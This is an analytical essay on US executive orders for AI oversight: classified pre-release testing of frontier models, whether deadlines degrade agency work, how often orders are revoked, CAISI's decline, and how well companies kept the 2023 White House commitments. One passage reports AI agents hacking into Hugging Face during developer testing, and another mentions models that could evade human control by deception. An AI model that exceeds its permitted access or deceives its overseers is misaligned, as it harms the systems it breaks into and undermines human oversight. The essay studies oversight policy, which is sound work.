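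Because of the secrecy, outsiders also cannot tell a serious framework from an empty one. The Stanford researchers spotted the Department of Energy's empty plan under the 2019 AI order because the department had published it. If the August framework were equally thin, only the companies and officials involved would know. They might have little reason to complain, because the companies benefit from a scheme that requires little of them and the officials can report that they met the President's deadline.

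The NSA's double role makes mistakes harder to catch. If its benchmark missed a new way of attacking industrial control systems, a model with that skill could score below the threshold, and the government would not ask for early access to it. Officials would have no reason to examine the model more closely, and no outside assessor would see the result. Such an error would be easier to find in a public benchmark, because independent researchers could run their own tests and compare results.

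CAISI used to provide some of that public information. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the centre tested frontier models before release and told the public about their capabilities, and that the White House curbed its work in June. The classified programme was therefore taking shape as the main public source of government test results was losing influence.

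Congress could check the framework without publishing it by holding closed hearings or asking GAO to review the internal documents. But by August, Congress had not received enough information to judge the framework. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that five Democratic senators had written to the White House to ask what criteria it used to evaluate models.

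### Producing a document and achieving a result

Section 3 required officials to have a benchmark and a framework by 1 August. It set no date by which they had to test a model, get a flaw fixed or help a hospital protect its network. Officials would still have met the deadline even if no company ever submitted a model.

Officials had also been getting early access without the framework. Google gave the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before its release in July, as Forlini reports, and the government worked with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements giving NIST, CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The framework may make such access more regular or extend it to more companies. To find out, someone would have to compare how many models officials saw,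 and how early, before and after August.

Even a framework that worked as planned would miss some dangers because government access may start too late. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents. According to 高, these incidents happened while the developers were testing their AI agents. Under the order, the government gets access at most 30 days before a developer shares its model with trusted partners, and such an incident may have happened by then.

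CISA's patching directive is much more closely tied to its result. CISA released it by a set date, and the directive gives agencies time limits for fixing vulnerabilities. Agencies must also let CISA scan their systems and must confirm every quarter which systems are exposed to the internet. CISA can therefore check whether a dangerous flaw remains after the time limit, whatever the agency reports. It can do this because the directive binds federal agencies, whereas section 3 depends on companies that may decline to take part.

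For the same reason, officials could not have promised in June to test every covered model before its release. They could still report how many models they had tested, how long they had spent on each and how many serious flaws the developers had fixed. These figures would reveal little about the threshold. Officials could raise the number of tested models by making each test shallower, but the figures would still show whether anyone was using the framework.

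It is also unclear who would answer for a poor result. 高 reports that the White House had put no single official in charge of AI oversight, and that the National Cyber Director and the Treasury and Commerce Secretaries were leading the work together. The order made several agencies jointly responsible for finishing the framework by 1 August, but made none of them responsible for what officials learned about the models afterwards.

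## Whether haste makes guidance worse

An agency can meet a short deadline and still produce a poor document. The best evidence comes from drug approvals and economic regulation, where researchers have found ways to measure the quality of an agency's work. It suggests that hurried work is often somewhat worse, but the samples are small, and FDA officials have challenged the most striking result. Nobody seems to have measured the quality of AI guidance similarly.

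### Drug approvals just before a deadline

For the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limits for reviewing new drugs. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, which paid for more staff, and in return set deadlines. The FDA got six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest, which Congress later cut to ten. It had to meet the deadline for 90% of drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

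In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadlines had more safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the finding. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) revisited the question with data covering a longer period.

They first checked whether the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months, and moved to the tenth month when the deadline was shortened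 to 10 months. That shift is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadline.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, the researchers compared those approved in the last two months before the deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience, the drug's priority status and the number of drugs already available for the same disease.

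Drugs approved just before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning on their label and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They also had about 70% more safety alerts, but companies were not significantly more likely to stop selling some of their dosage forms.

These estimates are very imprecise. Their standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the true effect could be small or very large.

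Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, argue that there may be no effect. They object that the 2012 study left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors. When they corrected the data and added plausible variables, the link between time limits and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was already involved in the dispute, having led the reply to the 2008 article, but errors in the data matter whoever finds them. However, Carpenter and colleagues had tried many versions of their analysis, including matching rushed drugs with similar ones, and none showed significantly fewer problems among the rushed drugs. The deadlines clearly caused a rush, but it remains uncertain whether the rush harmed patients.

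Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern around dates that no law sets. Regulators around the world approve unusually many drugs in December, at the end of each month and just before national holidays. In the Cato Institute's version of the paper, December accounts for 18.64% of approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, about two and a half times the average for the other months. Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines were linked to more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, most strongly for the drugs that regulators had rushed most.

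*FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the formal review deadlines did not drive this result. An FDA spokesperson responded that almost 40% of approvals came in December from the 1980s until 1992, and that the agency had spread them out more since. If so, the 1992 law may have replaced one rush at the end of the year with many smaller ones, since each drug now had its own deadline. The study also suggests that officials can rush to meet a date even when nobody would penalise them for missing it. That makes it relevant to executive orders, whose deadlines outsiders can't enforce.

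Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens in the last steps of a review, when the FDA settles the wording of a drug's label, including its warnings. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of too little time to review and debate applications. Once the agency had deadlines, it was also less likely to consult an outside advisory committee before approving a drug. It may have consulted committees even less just before a deadline, but only one of the researchers' two models showed a significant difference.

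Agencies also have a stronger incentive to meet a deadline than to decide well, because everyone can see a missed deadline, whereas the harm from a poor decision may take years to appear and be hard to trace to the rush. Officials working to a president's deadline face the same incentive. But patients benefit from getting a drug they need sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the drug-review deadlines may have done more good than harm overall.

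### Rules at the end of a presidency

Most tasks in AI orders end in a document. In that respect, research on federal rules is a closer comparison than research on drug reviews, which end in a decision to approve or reject. Agencies issue a burst of "midnight" rules in the last months of an outgoing administration, and critics have long suspected that these are careless.

*Does Haste Make Waste in Regulatory Analysis?* (McLaughlin and Ellig, 2010) tested this on 45 rules that agencies proposed in 2008, President George W. Bush's last full year in office. All were "economically significant", which usually means an expected effect of at least $100 million, and agencies have to publish an economic analysis with such rules. McLaughlin and Ellig gave each analysis up to five points on each of 12 criteria, for a maximum of 60. The criteria included whether readers could check the data and whether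 the agency had shown that there was a problem to solve, compared alternatives, and used the analysis in its decision.

The White House had told agencies to propose by 1 June any rule they wanted to finish before the President left office. The 23 rules that cleared White House review after that date averaged 26.6 points, nearly the same as the 27.8 for the 22 earlier ones. A larger gap appeared only when the researchers adjusted for "transfer" rules, which determine how the government spends or collects money, such as Medicare's annual payment rates. These rules usually come with thin analyses, and the 15 in the sample averaged 17 points, against 32 for the rest. After this adjustment, late proposals scored about five points lower than early ones, a gap equal to 19% of the overall average.

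*Does OIRA Review Improve the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis?* (McLaughlin and Ellig, 2011), by the same researchers, uses a stricter definition, counting a rule as a midnight rule only if it also became final between the election and the inauguration. With transfer rules excluded, the six midnight rules averaged 26.2 points and the other 24 averaged 34. White House reviews of midnight proposals were no shorter than those of other rules, so the weakness probably arose inside the agencies. Staff may have hurried the analysis, or the best analysts may have been busy with the change of administration.

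Six rules are a very small sample, and other results are mixed. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating at Midnight* (2012) uses the same scoring project and reports only slightly lower average scores for midnight rules, a difference that was not statistically significant. Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall's study of 109 major rules, which the Federalist Society cites, found much smaller net benefits for midnight rules. Haste could explain this, but an administration might also finish its most valuable rules early and leave the rest until the end.

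Rules finished at the end of a president's term are not always rushed. *In the Midnight Hour* (Balla, 2025) found that rules proposed early in the term and finished in this "midnight" period gave the public relatively ample opportunities to take part. Agencies had worked on those rules for years.

The 45 rules from 2008 also show that a simple comparison of rules with and without deadlines can mislead. The 12 rules with a statutory deadline averaged 22 points and the other 33 averaged 29, but nine of the 12 were transfer rules. Among the remaining rules, the three with a statutory deadline averaged 34.7 points, slightly more than the 32.2 for the 27 without one. The two best analyses in the sample accompanied rules with legal deadlines, a fuel economy standard for cars and an air quality standard for lead. In their 2011 article, McLaughlin and Ellig still conclude that statutory deadlines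 go with worse analysis, although they acknowledge that the number of transfer rules may explain the pattern.

Case studies can show more directly what a deadline does, though authors tend to choose cases that went badly. In 1987 Alden Abbott described several in which a deadline led an agency to forgo data or analysis that would have helped it judge a risk to people or the environment. McLaughlin and Ellig note that in some of these cases the agency had to decide before finishing its risk assessment. Whatever the average effect of deadlines, an agency that skips this step to save time has less evidence on which to base its decision.

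### Rules issued before the public can comment

An agency in a hurry can issue an interim final rule, which it makes without first publishing a proposal for comment. The usual legal justification is "good cause" to skip that step. McLaughlin and Ellig report that Gersen and O'Connell found rules with deadlines were more likely to be issued this way, and that deadlines reduced the number of comment periods on significant rules.

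In 2010 agencies issued eight major interim final rules to put parts of the Affordable Care Act into effect quickly. *Beware the Rush to Presumption, Part A* (Conover and Ellig 2012) examined what the accompanying economic analyses left out. The study's scores for these rules were lower than those for other federal rules, according to the Mercatus Center (2012), the free-market research group that published it. Another Mercatus brief describes a general pattern of exaggerated benefits, understated costs and cursory attention to equity. None of the eight analyses mentioned moral hazard (the tendency of people to be less careful about costs that someone else pays), which is a serious omission for rules about health insurance.

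Haste was less clearly to blame. Moral hazard is a basic idea in insurance, and an analyst needs very little time to mention it. A companion paper, *Beware the Rush to Presumption, Part C*, calls the poor analysis a predictable result of how the administration and Congress chose to manage the process, given their political incentives in 2010. If officials did not want to draw attention to the costs of a new law, another six months might not have improved the analysis much.

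The Department of Homeland Security's interim rules from 2003 to 2007 also scored badly, earning only a quarter of the possible points for analysis. All of them had either a deadline from Congress or an instruction to act quickly. But the department was new, so inexperience could explain some of the result.

Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers using one set of criteria, and their institution is generally sceptical of regulation. The criteria are less arbitrary because they come from government instructions to agencies. But they measure how well an agency explained a rule, and McLaughlin and Ellig acknowledge that nobody has shown how closely this corresponds to whether the rule works.

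An agency that skips public comment can also lose part of its rule in court. In the *Texas Medical Association* case, a federal court struck down a key provision of an interim final rule under the No Surprises Act, which deals with unexpected medical bills, and rejected the agencies' claim that they had good cause to skip comment. But a series of posts in Notice & Comment argues that the court read the Act too narrowly and was also wrong about good cause. If so, the agencies lost because of a disputed interpretation, and more time might not have changed the outcome.

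### Why hurried and unhurried work are hard to compare

Each measure of quality captures something different:

| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later safety problems | Dangers that emerge after a decision | They can take years to appear, and some go unreported |
| Scores for economic analysis | Whether an agency showed its evidence and considered alternatives | A well-argued rule can still fail, and a poorly argued one can work |
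| Court losses | Legal and procedural errors that somebody sued over | Judges may be wrong, and guidance that binds nobody seldom reaches court |
| Later corrections | Mistakes that an agency found and fixed | A careful agency may correct more, and a new president may replace sound work |

The larger difficulty in measuring the effect of haste is that tasks with short deadlines also tend to be urgent, politically important or poorly understood, and any of these can affect the quality of the guidance. To isolate that effect, someone would have to give the same task to similar teams and vary only the time allowed.

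The FDA, for example, may approve straightforward drugs early and take until the deadline to decide on doubtful ones. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline would then have more safety problems even if a longer review would have found nothing new. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for each drug's novelty and its maker's experience to address this, but such data can't capture everything that made a reviewer hesitate.

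The bias can also go the other way. If an agency assigns its best staff to an urgent rule, the rule may be good despite the rush, but the work those people would otherwise have done will suffer. A study that scores only the urgent rule would miss that harm.

### What the AI record shows

The federal government's AI guidance is even harder to assess, because it has no clear sign of failure comparable to a drug withdrawal, and nobody has scored it as systematically as the 2008 rules were scored.

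OMB published a draft of its March 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI and took public comments before finishing it, so a presidential deadline doesn't have to rule out consultation, even for guidance that covers the whole government. But OMB had a head start on the draft, and an agency starting from nothing would have found it much harder to fit in a round of comments.

OMB replaced its AI memoranda in 2025 because President Trump objected to the policy in them. He would presumably have objected even if OMB had spent three years on them, so the replacement isn't evidence that the earlier work was careless. The number of later changes to AI guidance is therefore a poor measure of its quality unless the agency explains what it was correcting.

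A final text isn't always better than its draft. The White House cut early access from 90 days in the draft to 30 in the final June 2026 order, which suited companies' release schedules but left officials a third as much time to find a dangerous capability. Whether this improved the order depends on whether the companies' schedules or the officials' time matters more.

Haste had little to do with some of the worst AI documents, and more time would probably not have helped. The Department of Energy had about six months to write its empty plan for regulating AI under the 2019 order, and many agencies had still not published a list of their AI uses months after the deadline.

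Outside scrutiny helped more. Several agencies published a list or an explanation after the Stanford researchers pointed out the gaps. Nobody outside the process can point out gaps in the August 2026 framework because it is unpublished.

### Which tasks can tolerate haste

The case for short deadlines is fairly strong in AI policy. A deadline that someone cares about can make officials give a task the attention it needs, as seems to have happened with OMB's memorandum once President Biden set a date for it. Delay can also make guidance worse, because a document that takes as long as the average binding rule may describe models that hardly anyone still uses. Imperfect guidance that agencies can use now may be better than more careful guidance that is outdated when it appears.

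That argument relies on somebody finding the mistakes and correcting them before they do much harm. Whether this is likely depends on the task.

A short deadline can work for an inventory of AI uses, because officials know how to make a list, readers can point out what is missing, and the agency can add an entry the next day. Short deadlines also suit CISA's June 2026 directive on software flaws, because patching is familiar work and CISA can check the results itself. If CISA has ranked some flaws badly, it can issue a new instruction.

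Guidance on how agencies should use AI needs more care, because hundreds of offices may change their contracts and procedures to follow it, and reversing a mistake means changing them all again. A deadline of a few months seems workable if the agency already has a draft and leaves time for comments. The evidence on interim rules is a reason not to skip comments, though it doesn't prove that skipping them caused the poor analysis.

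Haste is most dangerous when officials have to decide how to test a model or which results should cause concern. There are few settled methods for this, so the work is more like a difficult drug review than compiling a routine list. An error can stay hidden until the developer has released the model, when it may be too late to correct. The June 2026 order gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests and a threshold, which is work of this kind.

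## How quickly executive orders are reversed

Presidents leave most executive orders in force, but President Biden's main AI orders did not last long. The 2023 order was in force for less than 15 months, and a January 2025 order on data centres for just over six months. Some of the work agencies did under the 2023 order survived, mostly where a law also required it or the new administration wanted much the same thing.

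### How long orders usually last

*Persistent Unilateral Action* notes the common assumption that an executive order is easier to reverse than a law because a new president can do it alone. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) studied when presidents use this power, using official tables that record what became of each order since 1937. Presidents were less likely to revoke an order if it rested on a statute, concerned foreign policy, or was issued when the president and Congress were at odds.

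A later manuscript, *Between Two Fires*, also covers amendments. Presidents altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more than one group. Among 2,951 non-ceremonial orders from 1955 onwards, an order had a 1.1% chance of revocation in an average year.

In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky corrected errors in Thrower's data and extended them to 2021. They count about 1,600 revocations among some 6,500 orders, or roughly a quarter. More than 360 of those revocations come from a single order in 1986, in which President Reagan revoked old orders that the White House called "obsolete or inactive". Without that order, the share would be about 19%.

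They also found that most of Thrower's results are fragile. The same factor could appear to raise the risk of revocation, lower it or make no difference, depending on which control variables they included. The result that held up best was that presidents tend to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with.

These shares understate how many orders will eventually be revoked, because future presidents can still revoke the recent ones. They also don't measure whether the remaining orders have any effect. Agencies can neglect an order that is still in force, as many did with the 2019 and 2020 AI orders.

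### Why the risk rises when the presidency changes party

In April 1992, President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. President Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, President George W. Bush reversed Clinton's in February 2001, and President Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*. Clinton's order and the younger Bush's each lasted about eight years and ended within weeks of the next president's inauguration.

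Most orders are less contentious. Lowande and Poznansky estimate that an average order has an 11% chance of being revoked during the next presidential term, and that this chance is about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president comes from the other party.

New presidents have usually revoked few of their predecessors' orders. *Between Two Fires* reports that in their first year George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama nine of Bush's and Trump 11 of Obama's. Each predecessor had signed between about 275 and 365 orders, so even after a change of party, the new president revoked only 3% to 7% of them in his first year.

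The political scientist James Pfiffner and his student Josh Lee counted the executive orders each new president reversed in the first 30 days, and found few. Obama reversed the most, with eight, and nine other presidents reversed three or fewer, according to George Mason University's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017). The average number of reversals per year was also not much different after a change of party.

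These counts are no longer a good guide. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda, including the 2023 AI order.

That order was also more likely than most to be revoked. *Between Two Fires* found that presidents more often revoke orders that are long or well known, and orders by presidents whose views are far from their own. They also revoke more orders when their own party controls Congress, as President Trump's did in 2025. The odds of revocation were 86% lower when the other party did, presumably because it could retaliate.

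To see why timing matters, suppose that a contentious order has a 40% chance (an invented figure) of being revoked over eight years, and that the presidency changes party once in that time. If the risk were the same every year, an order still in force would have a 6.2% chance of being revoked each year, which gives it a 60% chance of surviving all eight. If the whole risk fell on the day the other party took over, it would be zero before that day and 40% on it. The table gives the chance of revocation within two years of signing.

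| When the President signs the order | Constant yearly risk | Risk concentrated at the change of party |
|---|---|---|
| Just after an inauguration | 12% | 0% |
| 15 months before the other party takes over | 12% | 40% |

Before an election, nobody knows whether the presidency will change party. If the odds of a change are even, the second order's concentrated risk is 20%, still well above the constant risk.

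President Biden signed the 2023 order almost 15 months before his term ended. At the historical average revocation rate of 1.1% a year, it would have had a 1.3% chance of being revoked by inauguration day. The order's longest deadlines were 540 days, so those tasks fell due in April 2025, three months after President Trump revoked the order. Anyone judging whether a dated task will survive can therefore start by checking whether its deadline falls before the next inauguration.

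### The AI record so far

The table shows how long the main Biden-era AI measures lasted.

| Measure | Start | End | Days | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 AI order | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025 | 448 | President Trump revoked it |
| OMB memorandum on agencies' use of AI | 28 March 2024 | 3 April 2025 | 371 | OMB replaced it |
| National security memorandum on AI | 24 October 2024 | 5 June 2026 | 589 | President Trump replaced it |
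| Chip-export rule | 13 January 2025 | 13 May 2025 | 120 | The Commerce Department announced its withdrawal |
| Data-centre order | 14 January 2025 | 23 July 2025 | 190 | President Trump revoked it in an order of his own |

President Biden signed the data-centre order six days before he left office. It told the Departments of Defense and Energy to find federal land where companies could build large AI data centres. President Trump revoked it in July 2025, but his replacement order also offers federal land for data centres. For a company hoping to build on such a site, the change from one order to the other mattered less than the conditions attached to the land.

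The chip-export rule would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It took effect in January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Companies that had spent four months preparing to comply no longer needed to.

A change of party doesn't always end an AI order. President Biden kept both AI orders from President Trump's first term, and agencies were still working on the 2020 order's requirements in 2024. In June 2025, President Trump amended a cybersecurity order that President Biden had signed in his last week in office, dropping some of its AI tasks and keeping others. Both presidents wanted agencies to use AI and defend their networks, so neither had much reason to replace the other's orders entirely.

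### Changes of course within one administration

A president can change his mind about an executive order. The White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch President Trump sign an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026, then cancelled the event that day. Tech Policy Press reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had campaigned against the order overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026).

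Twelve days later, he signed a nearly identical order without a ceremony. The main known change cut government access from 90 days to 30.

None of the studies of how long orders last would include this episode, because they count only signed orders. It came during a larger shift in the administration's policy. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes how the administration first gave technology companies a relatively free hand and then took a more cautious stance in two directives in June 2026. That month the Commerce Department also restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and reversed the decision within three weeks.

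A deadline can therefore move even if it falls between two inaugurations. This risk may be particularly high in AI policy, where one new model, such as Mythos, can change officials' minds and a few company leaders can reach the President overnight.

### What survived revocation

When President Trump revoked the 2023 order, he did not automatically cancel what agencies had done under it. Three days later, he told his advisers to review all of those actions and identify any that conflicted with his own policy. If an agency could not undo an action immediately, officials were to grant every available exemption from it until then, according to the Federal Register. A requirement could therefore lose much of its effect well before an agency formally removed it.

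The main loss for the oversight of frontier models was the requirement to report large training runs. Under the 2023 order, the Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The companies had to report their safety test results and how they protected their models from theft. In September 2024 the department proposed a binding rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Biden left office, and the requirement lapsed with the order.

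Nothing equivalent has replaced the 2023 order. The June 2026 order is voluntary and covers only cyber capabilities. The 2023 order's definition of a dangerous model, which AGORA reproduces, also included models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons and models that could evade human control by deception.

OMB had issued two memoranda, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. It replaced both in April 2025 but kept much of their structure. Agencies still need a chief AI officer, a public list of their AI uses and extra precautions for the riskiest ones, although the new memoranda put more weight on adopting AI quickly.

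The AI in Government Act probably helped, since it still requires such guidance. The new guidance has also gained some standing of its own. In June 2026, President Trump asked officials to keep the rules for AI in national security systems consistent with it to the extent appropriate.

The 2023 order required NIST to write two supplements on generative AI, one to its general framework for managing AI risks and one to its guidance on secure software. NIST published both in July 2024. Neither was binding, so they had no legal force to lose when the order was revoked, and companies could keep using them. NIST had published the general framework in January 2023, before the order, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan later called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. NIST's guidelines on preventing misuse of the most capable models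 were still a draft when President Biden left office, which made them easier to abandon.

In October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which covered military and intelligence uses of AI (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*). It remained in force for 501 days under President Trump, who then rescinded it and its "associated guidance" in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026).

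Experts disagree about how much Trump's national security AI memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from governance to speed. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, sees "more continuity than change" in the policy itself, because both presidents made human commanders responsible for how the military uses AI. In the same essay, part of *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz), he is less sure that anyone trusts this White House to carry out the policy.

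Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, points to a change that matters more for frontier models. The Biden administration sent them to NIST, a civilian body, for voluntary testing. Under the new approach, the security agencies do their own testing, and requirements are set through contracts. Both views can be right, since Horowitz writes mainly about principles and Nguyen about who does the work.

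President Trump also left a gap when he replaced the memorandum. He rescinded the old guidance on 5 June 2026 but gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems. Until the new policy was issued, whether on time or late, agencies could presumably follow their internal rules but had no common policy to check them against.

### The fate of CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST shortly after the 2023 order. The institute outlasted that order, and the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with President Trump's preferred term for AI.

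The centre kept testing models after the first renaming, and companies' agreements to give it early access also outlasted the revocation. Its position got much worse in 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, reports that the administration hired a new director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The investigation also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

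The White House has meanwhile taken more control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that three of its senior officials would move there and report to the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they are consistent with each other.

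Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but a better-funded centre would be of limited use to outsiders if it still published nothing.

CAISSI never closed, and it still has staff, a budget and access to models. But it is a poor example of an institution that survived a change of president, because it has lost its permanent leadership and much of its independence, and the public no longer sees its results. None of these changes required a president to revoke an order.

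### Why some results outlast the order

Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents revoked 21% of orders with effects that are hard to undo, such as selling property, releasing secrets or assigning land to a new use, compared with 30% of the rest. In one of their cases, President Obama ordered the recall of some military equipment from local police in 2015. President Trump revoked the order two years later, but the recalled equipment did not go back into circulation, partly because the Pentagon had already destroyed some of it.

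Most tasks in AI orders have no hard-to-reverse effects. Lowande and Poznansky generally count task forces, advisory bodies and new procedures as easy to reverse, and these make up a large part of the AI orders. They found that most orders had hard-to-reverse effects until the early 1950s, but about one in five has had them since the Reagan administration.

Some results of AI orders can still last:

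- A contract continues until it expires or someone ends it. In NSPM-11, President Trump told national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy, but only as far as the law permits, and he allowed waivers of up to a year where an agency still needs the company.
- Staff who have learned to test models keep that skill when an order ends. They can also leave, as several people at CAISSI have.
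- A company that has changed its release process to include government testing may keep doing so because changing back would take work, or because its customers expect it.
- The government can withdraw a published standard, but it can't retrieve the copies or stop other countries from using it.

Officials also retained what they learned from companies' reports in 2024, but that information has lost most of its value because those models are now obsolete. Knowledge of how to run a test stays useful for longer.

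Binding rules are harder to reverse than executive orders, because an agency usually has to go through notice and comment again to repeal one, and opponents can then sue. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because the vehicle safety agency had not adequately explained the repeal. If a repeal takes as long as the average rulemaking, a new administration needs one to two years to remove a rule, whereas President Trump revoked the 2023 order on the first day of his second term.

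Even a final rule can sometimes be reversed quickly. Congress can use a fast procedure to cancel rules that an agency finished in the last months of the previous administration. An agency can also stop enforcing a rule while it works on the repeal, as the Commerce Department did with the chip-export rule. Export controls are largely exempt from notice and comment, so the department can remove them almost as easily as it imposes them. This exemption matters because export controls are among the few binding rules that the executive branch has applied to frontier AI. An agency can drop a proposed rule, like the one on quarterly reports, without having to repeal it.

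### Whether easy reversal is an advantage

Supporters of executive action can reply that reversal lets governments correct mistakes. Nobody knew in 2023 which tests would matter in 2026, and a president who finds that a threshold is wrong can change it in a day. NSPM-11 makes some use of this flexibility by requiring annual reviews of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and of agencies' other AI guidance. Easy reversal also let President Trump change course after Mythos appeared.

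This is a good argument for keeping technical details out of laws, but it is less convincing as a defence of what happened in 2025. President Trump revoked the 2023 order before having his advisers review the work done under it, so the reporting duty ended before anyone had publicly assessed whether it was useful. Another 498 days passed before he signed an order on early access to frontier models. Senator Warner's complaint that the administration had to redo what it had dismantled is fair on this point, though the new system differs in design and covers fewer dangers.

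Presidents also revoke orders much more often than they revise them. In the data behind *Between Two Fires*, they revoked 972 orders and made substantive amendments to 330. Some revocations surely corrected mistakes, and others removed orders that had served their purpose. But a president who wanted only to fix part of an order could amend that part.

Expecting an order to be reversed can also weaken it while it is still in force. Agencies have less reason to build expensive testing facilities, and companies have less reason to reorganise their release processes, if they expect the next president to drop the policy. These investments are the most likely to outlast the order, so an order that everyone expects to be temporary will probably have less lasting effect.

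## Whether executive commitments change what AI companies do

By the end of 2024, researchers could verify that AI companies had done about half of what they promised the White House in 2023, and the companies had commercial reasons to do some of that work anyway. The clearest changes in what companies did came in June 2026, when Anthropic took two models offline because of an export-control order and OpenAI narrowed a launch at the government's request. Neither change came from a deadline in an executive order or a voluntary agreement.

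### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, to share information about risks with each other and governments, and to protect unreleased model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated images and sound, public reports on what models can and can't do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

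The companies agreed to start immediately and set no later dates, so nobody can calculate how often they acted on time. The White House also didn't create a system for checking compliance.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

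The average score was 53.3%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores average 17%.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, got no points for this commitment, and no company got full marks. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could be seen to share non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. They were also the only companies whose testing covered every type of risk in the commitments.

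These promises are among the most important for oversight, because officials can't judge a model they know nothing about, and testing a model before release achieves less if someone can steal it. Companies did much better on public reporting. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is information they also use to sell them.

The scores could be too low, because companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. But for each security indicator, at least one company published enough evidence to meet it, so the others could probably have disclosed something without helping thieves.

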